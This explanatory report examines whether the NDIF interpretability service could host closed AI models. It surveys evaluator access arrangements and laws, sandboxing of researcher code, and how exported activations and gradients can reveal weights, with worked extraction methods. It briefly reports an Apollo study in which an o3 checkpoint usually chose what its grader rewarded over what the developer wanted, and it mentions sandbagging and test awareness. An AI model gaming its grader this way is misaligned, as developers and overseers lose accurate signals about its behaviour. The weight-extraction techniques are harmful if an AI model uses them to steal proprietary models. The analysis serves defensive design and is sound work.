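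Outside researchers have also fine-tuned unreleased versions of a closed model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a study in which Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, fine-tuned several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different stages of training). In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint chose 87% of the time to do what the grader would reward over what the developer wanted, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. Ordinary customers can't compare stages of training like this, but measuring the models' behaviour didn't require reading their activations.

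Government institutes have had similar early access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that the US and UK institutes had tested early versions of o3. The US institute looked at o3's cyber and biological abilities. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute recorded that outside assessors could use a version that had no filters and had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Neither account mentions activations or gradients. The UK institute used Llama when it studied sandbagging with probes in the auditing game described earlier.

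Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for work such as probing activations, but that this usually requires a close relationship with the developer. Their example is evaluators who work for the developer. They don't name an outside organisation that has had such access, though government institutes may have studied a closed model's internals without saying so publicly.

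### Google's sealed test

The best-documented attempt to let two organisations work on a closed model without trusting each other took place in summer 2026. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, wanted to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions without showing them to Google. Google didn't want to hand over the model's weights.

They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. According to Trask and colleagues, each side checked a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, which would have changed if anyone had altered the program. Google then sent in the weights and AVERI sent in the questions, both encrypted. The test could run only after both sides had approved the code. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and it graded them itself.

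Either side could hide sensitive parts of its code from the other, as long as those parts used only approved functions that could not send data out. This resembles NDIF's original intervention graph, which also limited researchers to permitted operations. In the test, however, Google's software contained functions the evaluators couldn't inspect, and replacing them was too much work for a pilot. Google's own services also verified the enclave's fingerprint. AVERI knew some of Google's code was hidden and accepted the arrangement.

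For NDIF, the pilot is most relevant to a developer-run service or a relay, because it shows how researchers might hide their experiments from the company whose machines they use. It doesn't show that this would work for research on internals, because it was a black-box test in which AVERI received the model's answers but not its activations. It also used only a small model on a single GPU. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and that nobody published a safety score.

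Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing NVIDIA, and say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. The obstacle would be bigger on NDIF than in a one-off audit, because a researcher exploring a model may write a new experiment every few minutes, and two organisations can't review each one by hand.

In 2024, Anthropic tried a smaller version in an enclave with the UK institute and OpenMined, which makes privacy software. They tested the procedure on GPT-2, whose weights are public, and five rows of a biology dataset, so none of Anthropic's secrets were at risk.

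### Letting evaluators into the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside experts work inside the companies as "embedded evaluators". According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds its models. The pledges are voluntary and don't specifically include access to activations, gradients or weights.

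Anthropic gave the first detailed example on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risk, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

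OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of their work:

- Apollo Research examines whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, with a team of six for four months.
- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
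- Transluce, a non-profit that audits AI models, reviews the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests in a six-week project.
- Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, analyses model internals to help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest case so far of a developer giving an outside organisation access to a closed model's internals. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. thezvi thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also argues that the four agreements provide far less than the employee-level access OpenAI had promised, because they are brief, restrict whom the assessors can talk to, and don't include checks on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms.

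Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, and Sarah Schwettmann, a co-founder of Transluce, wrote the 2025 proposal with Bau and one other co-author. Their organisations now have access to OpenAI's models through private agreements rather than a shared service.

These agreements make it harder to argue that developers will never let outsiders study their models' internals. But they reduce the pressure on a company to join NDIF, because it can point to outside scrutiny with a scope and participants it chose. Academics gain less from these agreements. The developer still holds the weights and can see the work, and someone who doubts Goodfire's results can't repeat the analysis without an agreement of their own.

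### Why a developer might agree

Developers say they value independent scrutiny. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such testing helps check safety claims, find blind spots and make the company's evaluations more trustworthy. Google's researchers add in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that policymakers and customers need to trust test results, which is difficult if a model may have seen the questions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, says outside assessors can help confirm that a company's own tests measure what they should.

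These are all reasons to allow some outside testing, but a developer can get much of the benefit through an API or embedded evaluators. Bau's case for NDIF depends more on what a large and varied group of researchers could find. He argues that companies building on a closed model would invest more if they could inspect and control it, so the developer would gain customers. Researchers might also find faults in the model or develop better ways to monitor it, without the developer paying for the work.

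In 2025, Bau and colleagues added an argument about competition with China. They wrote that researchers studying how reasoning models work had concentrated on DeepSeek-R1 because OpenAI gave no access to the internals of its own models. A Chinese model was therefore shaping the field, although they considered OpenAI's better. OpenAI has since weakened this argument by publishing the gpt-oss models, which give researchers an American reasoning model to study without exposing the company's commercial models.

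OpenAI's release also doesn't fix another problem with the argument, which is that the developer alone would bear the risk to its weights, while most of the benefit of better interpretability research would go to the whole field, including the developer's competitors. A company might reasonably support a shared service but prefer that another company's model go first.

### Why a developer might refuse

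The most obvious reason is the value of the weights. Trask and colleagues, half of whom list Google as an affiliation, say frontier weights represent "massive capital investment", intellectual property and abilities that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. This is mainly an objection to depositing the weights with NDIF or another host. If the developer runs the service, the weights stay on its own machines, and it only has to guard against what researchers could extract through their experiments.

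But developers would still have objections even if their weights were perfectly safe. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators could reveal trade secrets in their findings or take those secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

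One of the main attractions of Bau's network is that a researcher could compare Claude with GPT in one afternoon if several developers offered the same interface. Developers that don't want an evaluator to work for two of them at once may not welcome this, although a remote researcher would see much less of a company than someone in its offices.

Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests a more specific obstacle, the secrecy of its models' architecture. The company withholds this information even from METR staff working on its premises. But nnsight gives every user the name and shape of each layer, so unless the software were changed, Anthropic would have to show NDIF's users architectural details it won't show METR. It could perhaps give the layers invented names and expose only a few, but researchers could then run fewer kinds of experiment.

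Developers and academics also want different things from publication. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Developers may consider information a trade secret even when evaluators need it to explain a risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have since denied seeking approval over everything evaluators write. Under OpenAI's terms for GPT-5, evaluators who independently tested released models could already publish without approval, but tests before release came with a confidentiality agreement. A released model would therefore probably cause fewer disputes than an unreleased one.

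Finally, researchers might discover ways to attack the model, a risk that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge in their paper's ethics statement. An attack developed with Claude's own gradients would immediately threaten its customers. The same access also lets friendly researchers find the weakness first, so how a developer weighs this risk depends on whom it expects NDIF to admit.

### What the law requires

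A law could change this calculation by requiring developers to provide access to internals anyway. So far, the rules on outside evaluation do not appear to require that.

Of the laws that MINT Research describes, Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. As MINT Research describes it, the law doesn't specifically require developers to open their models' internals. The audits check compliance, so an auditor may need company documents more than activations. Carly Tryens of AVERI, which supported the bill, argues that rules of this kind require security and privacy but don't explain how to achieve them, and she wants lawmakers to require deeper access.

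In the European Union, developers that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The Code doesn't settle what counts as adequate, so an evaluator could argue that it needs the model's activations to investigate a certain risk, and the developer could reply that a version of the model without filters is enough.

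Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the law or to investigate a serious risk. It can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The article doesn't list activations, gradients or weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover an interface like nnsight. Of the measures discussed here, this one is the most likely to compel access to internals. The access would go to the Commission and its appointed experts, so academics pursuing their own questions would not benefit directly.

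Evaluators are pressing for deeper access. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without it, governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to check developers' claims that they can keep their AI under control. It says this could undermine the EU rules and state laws in California and New York. Apollo earns money from such evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome, but evidence that models can recognise safety tests gives its concern some weight.

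Regulators have no accepted standard to cite. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) calls for controlled access to internals and contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which has recognised international guidelines. The standards group that Bau and colleagues wanted at NIST could have helped fill this gap. If a regulator later demanded access to internals, developers could provide it through a working nnsight service without handing over their weights.

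## What would have to change in NDIF's software before it could hold secret weights?

The NDIF team wrote its software for models that anyone can download. The software has to stop one researcher from disrupting another's experiment, but it has never had to hide a model from the people studying it. For a closed model, the interface would have to describe much less of the model, and the server would have to keep researchers' code away from the weights. NDIF's original design, which accepted only a list of permitted operations, was a reasonable starting point for both. Since 2025 the library has let researchers run ordinary Python instead, which is more convenient for work on open models but makes NDIF harder to adapt to closed ones.

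### What the interface reveals

These five features are harmless when the weights are public:

| What the software does now | What a user can learn or do | What a closed model would need |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop builds an empty copy of the model from its Hugging Face configuration | See the name, number and size of the layers | A short list of approved access points with neutral names |
| Anyone who can download the configuration can use the model | Use the model without a separate check by NDIF | A check on the server for every user and every request |
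| nnsight prints the source code of a layer | See how the layer computes its result | No source code |
| Experiments work with a copy of the weights | Read the weights | No access to the weights, copied or original |
| Researchers can run any layer on any input | Work out the weights of simple layers | A few ready-made calculations, and limits on combining edits with readings |

Layer names and sizes are enough to work out how large a model is. For GPT-2, nnsight prints a tree with 12 identical blocks, and each block outputs 768 activations per token. A block of this standard type has about 12 × 768² weights, or 7.1 million, so the twelve blocks have 85 million. The table that turns GPT-2's 50,257 possible tokens into activations adds 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million. The total, about 124 million, matches GPT-2's published size. Developers of closed models often keep this number secret, and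 a competitor could use it to estimate what a model costs to run.

A closed service could send the researcher's laptop a list of invented names for the places where the researcher may read or edit activations. This would hide the layers but not the model's width, because an activation vector from GPT-2 contains 768 numbers whatever the service calls the layer. To hide the width too, the service would have to return processed results, such as a probe's score, instead of raw activations.

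Researchers would also lose some of nnsight's help with debugging. The library can test an experiment on the researcher's laptop with dummy arrays, but only because it has the shape of every layer. NDIF could move this test to the server, but it would then have to edit the error messages, since a Python error normally includes the lines of code that failed, and some of those lines could come from the model's own code.

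The source code is more sensitive than the layer names. NDIF's description of nnsight 0.6.2 shows how a user can print the code of GPT-2's attention step, with each operation labeled, and then read any operation's result. GPT-2's code is public, but in a new closed model the same function could show a competitor exactly how the developer had changed the standard design. Anthropic, which keeps its models' architecture secret even from METR, would presumably insist on removing this function.

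NDIF checks a user's permission by having them download the model's configuration from Hugging Face, a check that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe as "naturally enforced". This is adequate for an open model, since anyone the developer has approved could download the weights too. But a configuration file doesn't identify the person who holds it. A user could pass it to a colleague, or write a program that contacts the server without going through nnsight.

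NDIF already gives each user a key, which the server could link to a list of the models, access points and operations that user is allowed. The server would have to check this list at every request and be able to cancel a key immediately. NDIF doesn't need such lists now, because it describes all its hosted models as open for public use. Agreements between the parties, rather than the software, should determine who receives a key to a closed model.

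Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also write that users can't access a model's parameters directly and instead "interact with a copy". This lets a researcher alter a weight without affecting the next user, but it doesn't keep the weight secret, because the copy contains the same values. The team's project website lists access to model parameters among nnsight's key features. A closed service would have to exclude the weights from everything experiments can refer to. It could still let researchers train a small add-on to the model without reading the original weights, though the trained add-on would contain some information about them.

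### How a researcher could read weights through permitted steps

Hiding the weights isn't enough if researchers can choose a layer's inputs and read its outputs. The output step of the toy model described earlier multiplies two activations by 0.5 and −1 and adds the results. A researcher who sets the activations to 1 and 0 gets a score of 0.5, which is the first weight, and can then set them to 0 and 1 to get the second, −1.

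The same method works on any layer that only multiplies and adds. In nnsight, researchers can apply a layer outside its normal place in the model. NDIF's example is the logit lens, a common technique that passes activations from some point inside the model straight to its last layer, to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. GPT-2's last layer turns 768 activations into 50,257 scores, one for each possible next token. If a researcher gives this layer a vector with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the scores are the weights attached to the first activation. Using one such vector for each of the 768 positions, all in a single batch, gives the researcher all 38.6 million of the layer's weights.

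A closed service could offer the logit lens as a ready-made function that accepts only activations from the current run and returns only the most likely words. That would stop direct calls, but a researcher could still extract weights with an ordinary intervention. The "truth" experiment sets three inputs of a layer in Llama to 10. A researcher could instead set one input of that layer to 1 and the rest to 0, then save the layer's output, which would again be a list of weights.

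The service would therefore have to control combinations of edits and readings. It could allow the "truth" experiment, which edits three inputs of a layer but needs only the model's next word, and refuse requests that both edit a layer's input and read that layer's direct output. A simpler rule would allow edits and readings only between whole blocks. A block contains several steps, some of which do more than multiply and add, so its output would not directly reveal its weights. But this rule would also exclude the "truth" experiment and most other work on single neurons. Under either rule, it would remain unclear how much a user could reconstruct from many permitted results.

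### From permitted operations to ordinary Python

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, the server never received a researcher's Python code. On the laptop, nnsight turned the experiment into an intervention graph, wrote the graph out as JSON, a plain-text data format, and sent that. A simplified graph for the "truth" experiment might look like this:

```json
[
  {"id": 1, "do": "get",  "from": "layer 16 input"},
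  {"id": 2, "do": "fill", "in": 1, "neurons": [394, 5490, 8929], "with": 10},
  {"id": 3, "do": "set",  "to": "layer 16 input", "value": 2},
  {"id": 4, "do": "get",  "from": "model output"},
  {"id": 5, "do": "save", "value": 4}
]
```

The server carries out each step in the list with its own code. If none of the permitted operations opens files or contacts other computers, an experiment can't do either. The server can also inspect the whole request before running any of it.

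The formal definition of the graph shows where a developer could add rules. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the model as a set of values V, such as activations, and a set of operations A, which in nnsight are the model's layers and their parts. An experiment adds its own values V′ and operations A′. Two kinds of connection join the experiment to the model:

- Getters carry values from the model into the experiment, so they are a subset of V × A′.
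- Setters carry results from the experiment back into the model, so they are a subset of V′ × A.

The published design's only rule about these connections is that they must not form a loop. For example, an experiment can't use the output of layer 20 to change the input of layer 16 in the same run, because layer 16 has already finished. A closed service could add two more rules. If R is the set of values that researchers may read and M is the set of operations whose inputs they may change, the server would accept a graph only if its getters lie within R × A′ and its setters within V′ × M. R would exclude the weights. The server could also compare each getter with each setter to catch the combinations described above.

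The published version would still have been too permissive for a closed model. It supported all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on arrays, and the team's stated requirements included letting researchers express every experiment they could run with PyTorch on their own hardware, where they can read the weights. A closed service would have to support fewer operations and aim for a narrower range of experiments.

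Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also relied on the graph to let users share a model safely. They consider it unsafe to share a model on a system that runs whatever code a researcher writes, as Anthropic's Garçon does.

Newer versions of nnsight work more like Garçon in this respect. According to NDIF's description of version 0.6.2, the library captures the code inside a trace and runs it "directly" in a separate worker thread. When the code requests a layer's output, the thread waits until the model reaches that layer, receives the actual array and continues. For version 0.8.4, NDIF tells researchers to write "ordinary Python against any internal value".

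This helps researchers, who can now use loops and conditions without learning special commands. For example, they can change a layer only while the model is writing its third word. But the server can no longer check an experiment by going through a short list of known operations, and no checker can predict what every possible Python program will do.

When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wrote that companies could adopt their system and keep their weights secret, they were describing the version that sent graphs. The claim may also be true of the current version, but it needs a different argument.

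### Why code next to the weights can read them

A process is a running program with its own memory, which the operating system normally prevents other programs from reading. A thread is a sequence of instructions running inside a process, and it shares memory with the process's other threads. If a researcher's code runs as a thread in the process that controls the model, the operating system doesn't stop that code from reading the weights.

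A user's code wouldn't need any clever technique to read the weights. Every trace refers to the model by name, and in PyTorch a user can normally read a layer's weights by adding `.weight` to the layer's name. The server could block this, but a Python program can reach the same object in many other ways, such as listing the objects in memory, looking up the variables of the function that called it, or following links from one object to another.

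Other software projects have found these routes hard to close. Hydra, a tool for configuring Python programs, blocks the entire standard module `inspect` because the module's functions expose live objects. It also blocks a form of the `vars` function that its developers consider safe, because they prefer a simple rule to one with exceptions. Vizro-AI, which runs code written by a language model, allows only certain modules and functions, but its developers warn that such safeguards "can never be 100% effective" and tell users to run the tool in an isolated environment.

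Bau's plan to protect closed models with download limits depends on solving this problem, because a limit works only if all data leaves through a route that NDIF measures. An experiment that could open its own network connection could send the weights elsewhere without adding to the user's download total.

### What sharing a model adds to the risk

Even with an open model, users of a shared service need protection from each other. One researcher's code might read another's prompts or results, or leave behind a change that affects later experiments. The graph design confined edits to a single run, but when users can run ordinary Python, the server must also ensure that nothing their code created remains after the run.

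Code can also block a service by accident. The Software Sustainability Institute, a UK organisation that supports research software, gives the examples of an endless loop that occupies the processor and a function that calls itself until the memory is full. In nnsight, one kind of loop over the words a model generates has no fixed end, so the thread keeps waiting for another word after the model has finished. NDIF would need time and memory limits that apply however the code is written.

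If NDIF ran several users' experiments in one batch, as the team planned, one research group could read another's unpublished safety test unless NDIF restricted two features of nnsight. nnsight already lets a researcher put several prompts into a batch, in blocks that can each access only their own prompt. However, a block with no prompt can access the whole batch, and one block can use values from another. Both features are useful when all the prompts belong to the same person, but in a shared batch NDIF would have to limit both to each user's own prompts.

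### What NDIF has published about its own protections

Outsiders can't tell from NDIF's general documentation which protections the service has. The server's README, the introductory guide that comes with its code, covers how to install, start and test the server, but not which Python modules an experiment can import, which requests it can make to the operating system, or whether it can use the network. A longer version that Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, copied in January 2026 also omits these details.

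NDIF may still have such limits. According to the README, developers should run the server in Docker containers, which give a program its own view of the files and processes on a machine. The longer version also mentions that the team configures the public service separately, so it may have protections that a developer's test copy lacks. But a container that holds both the model and the researcher's code would not separate the two. It is also unclear from NDIF's descriptions of nnsight whether the server runs experiments in the same process as the model, as the library does on a laptop.

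Some other projects publish this information. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, describes how its sandbox restricts untrusted code. The sandbox permits only listed requests to the operating system, gives the code an isolated set of files, and sends its network traffic through a separate proxy. A developer considering NDIF would want at least this much detail about the server, and the results of attempts to break out of it.

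### Keeping the code away from the weights

The measures available to NDIF protect against different people, so a closed model would probably need several of them.

| Measure | Protects the weights from researchers? | Protects researchers from each other? | Protects the weights from the host? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small set of permitted operations | Yes, if no permitted combination reveals them | Yes | No | Fewer kinds of experiment |
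| A separate process for the researcher's code | Yes, apart from what the activations reveal | Yes, if each user gets a new process | No | More engineering, especially for gradients |
| A separate copy of the model for each user | No | Yes | No | Many more GPUs |
| Human review of code | Only if reviewers catch every problem | Only if reviewers catch every problem | No | Staff time and delays |
| Confidential computing | No | No | Mostly | Special hardware and a more complicated set-up |

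Limiting researchers to a small set of permitted operations would largely return NDIF to the intervention graph. They might still be able to write experiments as they do now. nnsight already reads the structure of the code inside a trace before running it, so NDIF could try to translate simple Python into permitted operations and reject the rest. The Software Sustainability Institute describes a similar tool, Restricted Python, which runs only a chosen subset of the language. The server would have to do the translation or check its result, because a hostile user could alter their local copy of nnsight.

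Deciding which operations to permit is difficult. Reading an activation, replacing it, adding a vector to it and computing a probe's score would cover many common experiments. But a researcher who invents a new method often needs an operation that isn't yet permitted, and would have to ask the developer to add it. Each added operation could also reveal weights when combined with the existing ones.

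### A separate process for each experiment

A more flexible arrangement would keep ordinary Python but run it in a separate process from the trusted program that holds the model. When the model reached an approved access point, the trusted program would copy the activations to the researcher's process and wait. The researcher's code could do any calculation on them and send back a changed array. The trusted program would check that the array had the right shape, then let the model continue. nnsight already makes the researcher's thread wait for the model in much the same way, so NDIF would not need a new style of experiment.

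The two programs should exchange plain numbers rather than Python objects. An NVIDIA tool that fills in templates from outside users first converts the data to a JSON-compatible form, because full Python objects give an attacker more ways out of a sandbox. The program that holds the weights should also never accept objects from a researcher in pickle, Python's standard format for storing them, because opening pickled data can run code.

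Copying the data would take little time. The batch used earlier to compare NDIF with Petals produces about 5.2 megabytes of activations per layer, which would take about half a millisecond to copy within one machine at an assumed 10 gigabytes a second. Reading and replacing the activations of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would require about 34 milliseconds of copying, compared with about 5.6 seconds to send the same data over the network used in the Petals test.

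Gradients would be harder to support, because PyTorch computes them by following the calculation backwards and can't automatically follow it from one process into another. The trusted program and the researcher's process would have to pass gradients across the boundary at every point where the experiment had changed something. Researchers who train probes or add-ons may also need a GPU, which should be separate from the ones that hold the weights.

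A separate process doesn't help much if the researcher's code can escape from it into the program that holds the model. *Security model*, a page in the software company Union.ai's documentation, points out that what escaping code can reach depends on where the sandbox runs. NDIF could therefore put the researcher's process on a different machine with no internet connection. Copying data there over a fast local network would take longer than copying it within one machine, but much less time than sending it to the researcher's laptop.

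Keeping the code on the researcher's own computer, as Petals does, would be a poor choice for a closed model, because every intervention would send raw activations out of the service.

### A separate copy of the model for each user

Giving each researcher a private copy of the model, as Garçon does, would keep researchers from interfering with each other's work, but it wouldn't protect the weights from the researcher using the copy. Anthropic has less need for that protection in Garçon because the users are its own employees.

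Giving each researcher a separate copy of the model would also remove the main economic reason for NDIF, because ten researchers would again need ten times as many GPUs. NDIF could save GPUs by giving the same machines to one user at a time and reloading the model between users. But in the NDIF team's cluster tests, the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT took 23.7 seconds to load, and the patching experiment took 1.9 seconds. If each user ran one such experiment before the next reload, the machines would spend only about 7% of their time running experiments. If the researcher's code ran in a separate process, NDIF could replace just that process between users and leave the model loaded.

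### Why approving code is not enough

A developer might feel safer if someone read each experiment before it ran, as Google and AVERI did in their 2026 pilot. But a researcher who runs one experiment a minute on NDIF would produce 480 in an eight-hour day, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 40 hours. Reviewers could save time by approving a general procedure once and letting researchers change the prompts and layer numbers within set limits. This works well for routine tests but poorly for exploring a model.

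Review also fails badly if nothing else protects the secrets from approved code. PySyft is a library that lets people run calculations on data they aren't allowed to see. It comes from OpenMined, a privacy-software maker that took part in Anthropic's 2024 enclave test. Users submit Python functions, which the server runs after an approval step. According to *CVE-2026-31220 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, the server in PySyft versions 0.9.5 and earlier neither checks the submitted code for dangerous operations nor isolates it sufficiently.

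The security company Corgea reproduces the full description in *PySyft server-side arbitrary Python execution after code approval*. Once someone approves a function, PySyft runs it inside the server's own process, where it can do anything the server can, so an attacker could take over the server. The reviewer would therefore have to recognise every harmful function by reading it, and a single mistake could expose all the data.

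OSV's *GHSA-cfpg-c974-jfhq* (2026), the entry for the same flaw in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. That may be somewhat too high, because it is based on an attacker who needs no account and no help from anyone else, while the description mentions low-privileged users and an approval step. The standard formula gives 8.8 if the attacker needs a basic account and 8.0 if another person must also approve the code, and both scores are still serious.

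The PySyft flaw shows that a developer shouldn't accept review as a substitute for isolation, though it isn't evidence that NDIF has the same flaw. If the researcher's code ran in a sandbox without access to the weights or the network, a reviewer's mistake would do much less damage. Review would then be most useful for the few requests that need unusual permissions.

### Protecting the weights from the host

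The measures so far protect the weights from researchers. A developer that deposited its model with NDIF would also need to protect the weights from the people who run the machines. Confidential computing, the technology behind the secure enclave in Google's pilot with AVERI, addresses this by encrypting a program's memory while it runs. The developer would send its weights only after checking the signed fingerprint of the software that would receive them.

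NDIF would have to decide which software the fingerprint covers. The fingerprint can't cover the researchers' experiments, because these may change every minute and each change would produce a new fingerprint. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing software, has a similar problem with the programs that run its customers' AI models. Other organisations write these programs and update them often, so the company considers it impractical to review each version and include it in the fingerprint.

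Its solution is to put the changing program in a sandbox inside the encrypted environment. The encryption keeps the machine's owner out, and the sandbox prevents the program from writing customers' data to disk or sending it over the network. NDIF could do the same with researchers' code. The fingerprint would cover the program that holds the model and the sandbox, so the experiments inside the sandbox could change without affecting it. Encryption alone would not protect the weights from researchers, because their code would run inside the environment where the weights are readable.

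Confidential computing also requires the developer to trust the chip maker, whose signature certifies the fingerprint. Attackers with physical access to a machine have broken this kind of protection, and the host always has physical access. It would therefore make theft by a host's employee much harder, but the developer would still need to trust the data centre's physical security and staff. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would also need this protection across at least eleven GPUs and the connections between them, whereas Google's pilot used only one GPU.

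A developer that ran the service on its own machines wouldn't need to hide the weights from the host, but it would still need to isolate researchers' code. Researchers might still want an enclave to hide their test questions from the developer.

### How an experiment might run on a closed model

In the "truth" experiment, the laptop would download a list of access points instead of the model's configuration. One access point might be called "middle neurons", and the developer might allow researchers to edit these neurons but not read the layer's direct output. The researcher would write almost the same three lines as now, using the new name.

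When the request arrived, the server would check that the researcher's key allowed this edit on this model. It would start a new sandbox with no access to the network or other users' files, and run the researcher's code there. The program holding the model would process the prompt up to the chosen layer, set the three neurons to 10 and run the remaining layers. It would then pass the scores for the next word to the sandbox, where the researcher's code would pick the highest.

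The service would send back only the word "lie", add its size to the researcher's download total, and delete the sandbox. The researcher would get the same answer as today. Someone who tried to save the layer's direct output, print its source code or read its weights would get an error, and NDIF would record the attempt.

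## How much do exported activations and gradients reveal about the weights?

Even if a sandbox perfectly stops researchers' code from reading a closed model's weights, researchers still receive the outputs that the service permits. The model computes its activations and gradients from its weights, so someone who collects enough of them can work out the weights. For a single layer, this takes only school algebra. Copying a large model exactly would require hundreds of gigabytes of exported data, but some valuable secrets could be extracted with far less.

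### Copying one layer

Most of a language model's weights sit in layers that only multiply and add. Such a layer turns a list of input activations x into a list of outputs y by the rule y = Wx, where W is a table of weights, or matrix. To get each output, the layer multiplies the inputs by the weights in one row of W and adds the results. Here is W for a layer with three inputs and three outputs:

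```
 2   0   1
-1   3   0
 4   1  -2
```

In the toy model, a researcher can read one column of W by setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0. Setting x to (1, 0, 0) gives the first column, (2, −1, 4), and three such queries, one for each input, are enough to recover all nine weights.

Gradients reveal the rows of W. If g is the gradient of some result with respect to the outputs, the gradient with respect to the inputs is Wᵀg, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. A researcher who sets g to (1, 0, 0) gets the gradient of the first output alone, which is (2, 0, 1), the first row of W. In the simplest case, a linear model with a single output, one gradient reveals every weight, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*.

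The service could forbid researchers from setting x or g, but this wouldn't be enough. Suppose a researcher can only run ordinary prompts and read the layer's inputs and outputs. Three prompts happen to produce these values:

| Input x | Output y |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 5) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (1, 3, −1) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (3, −1, 2) |

Adding the first and third outputs, subtracting the second and halving the result gives (2, −1, 4), the first column again. The same method gives the other columns. In general, recovering the weights of a layer with n inputs takes n such input-output pairs, as long as no input list is a weighted sum of the others.

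In a language model, every token supplies one input-output pair for the layer. The batch used earlier to compare NDIF with Petals contained 640 tokens, so seven such batches would be enough for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The researcher would export about 73 megabytes, and many legitimate projects would export as much. A rule against editing a layer's input and reading its output in the same request would therefore not protect the layer. The service would have to stop users from reading both the layer's input and its output, even in separate requests, because the same prompt normally produces the same activations each time.

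If researchers can read and edit only between whole blocks, the algebra gets harder because each block also contains nonlinear steps. Milli and colleagues showed that such steps don't always protect the weights. They studied a network with one layer of neurons that output zero when their input is negative. The network's gradient stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, then jumps by exactly that neuron's weights, apart from the sign. Their algorithm finds these jumps by repeatedly halving a line between two inputs. It recovers an equivalent network, and the number of queries it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of neurons.

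The proof doesn't cover the blocks of a modern language model. It requires at least as many inputs as neurons, but a standard block has about four times as many neurons as inputs. A standard block also contains attention, which combines information from different tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives several reasons why attacks of this type haven't worked on commercial models. One is that customers can enter only whole tokens, so they can't make small changes to an input and observe the effect. NDIF would remove that obstacle because its users can set activations to any value. It would also let them attack one block at a time.

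### Why an exact copy takes so much data

None of these methods reduces the amount of data a thief has to take out. A file of n bits can have at most 2ⁿ possible contents, so a thief can use it to single out at most 2ⁿ models. If the unknown weights contain more than n bits of information, several models fit the file equally well, and the thief can't tell which is right. The thief's queries don't supply the missing information, because the thief wrote them without knowing the weights.

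Milli and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that their algorithm is close to the best possible. A network with d inputs and h neurons has dh + h weights, and each gradient query returns about d numbers, so no method can recover the weights with many fewer than h queries.

An exact copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take up 810 gigabytes, or less if compressed, because its 16-bit weights contain some redundancy. Carlini and colleagues note that companies typically run large models with 4 or 8 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy would take up about 203 gigabytes.

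These amounts are large for a researcher, but a network can transfer them in hours. At 60 megabytes a second, the speed of the network in the Petals test, 810 gigabytes takes three hours and 45 minutes and the 4-bit copy takes less than an hour. The copying could also take few requests, because a single batch can carry thousands of input lists. One request with 8,192 of them would copy an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix and return 134 megabytes. A patching experiment that returns 32 score differences exports only about a hundred bytes, so it would take eight billion of them to reach 810 gigabytes. Download volume therefore distinguishes theft from this kind of research much better than the number of requests does, which is why Bau's plan relies on download limits.

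The counting argument applies only to someone who wants an exact copy of all the weights and knows nothing about them beforehand. A thief who wants only one layer, already has a closely related model, or would accept an imitation of the model needs less data.

### What output scores reveal about the final layer

Logits are the scores that a model's final layer gives to the possible next tokens. GPT-2 computes its 50,257 logits from only 768 activations, so the logits can't vary independently, and an outsider who collects enough of them can work out how many activations they are computed from.

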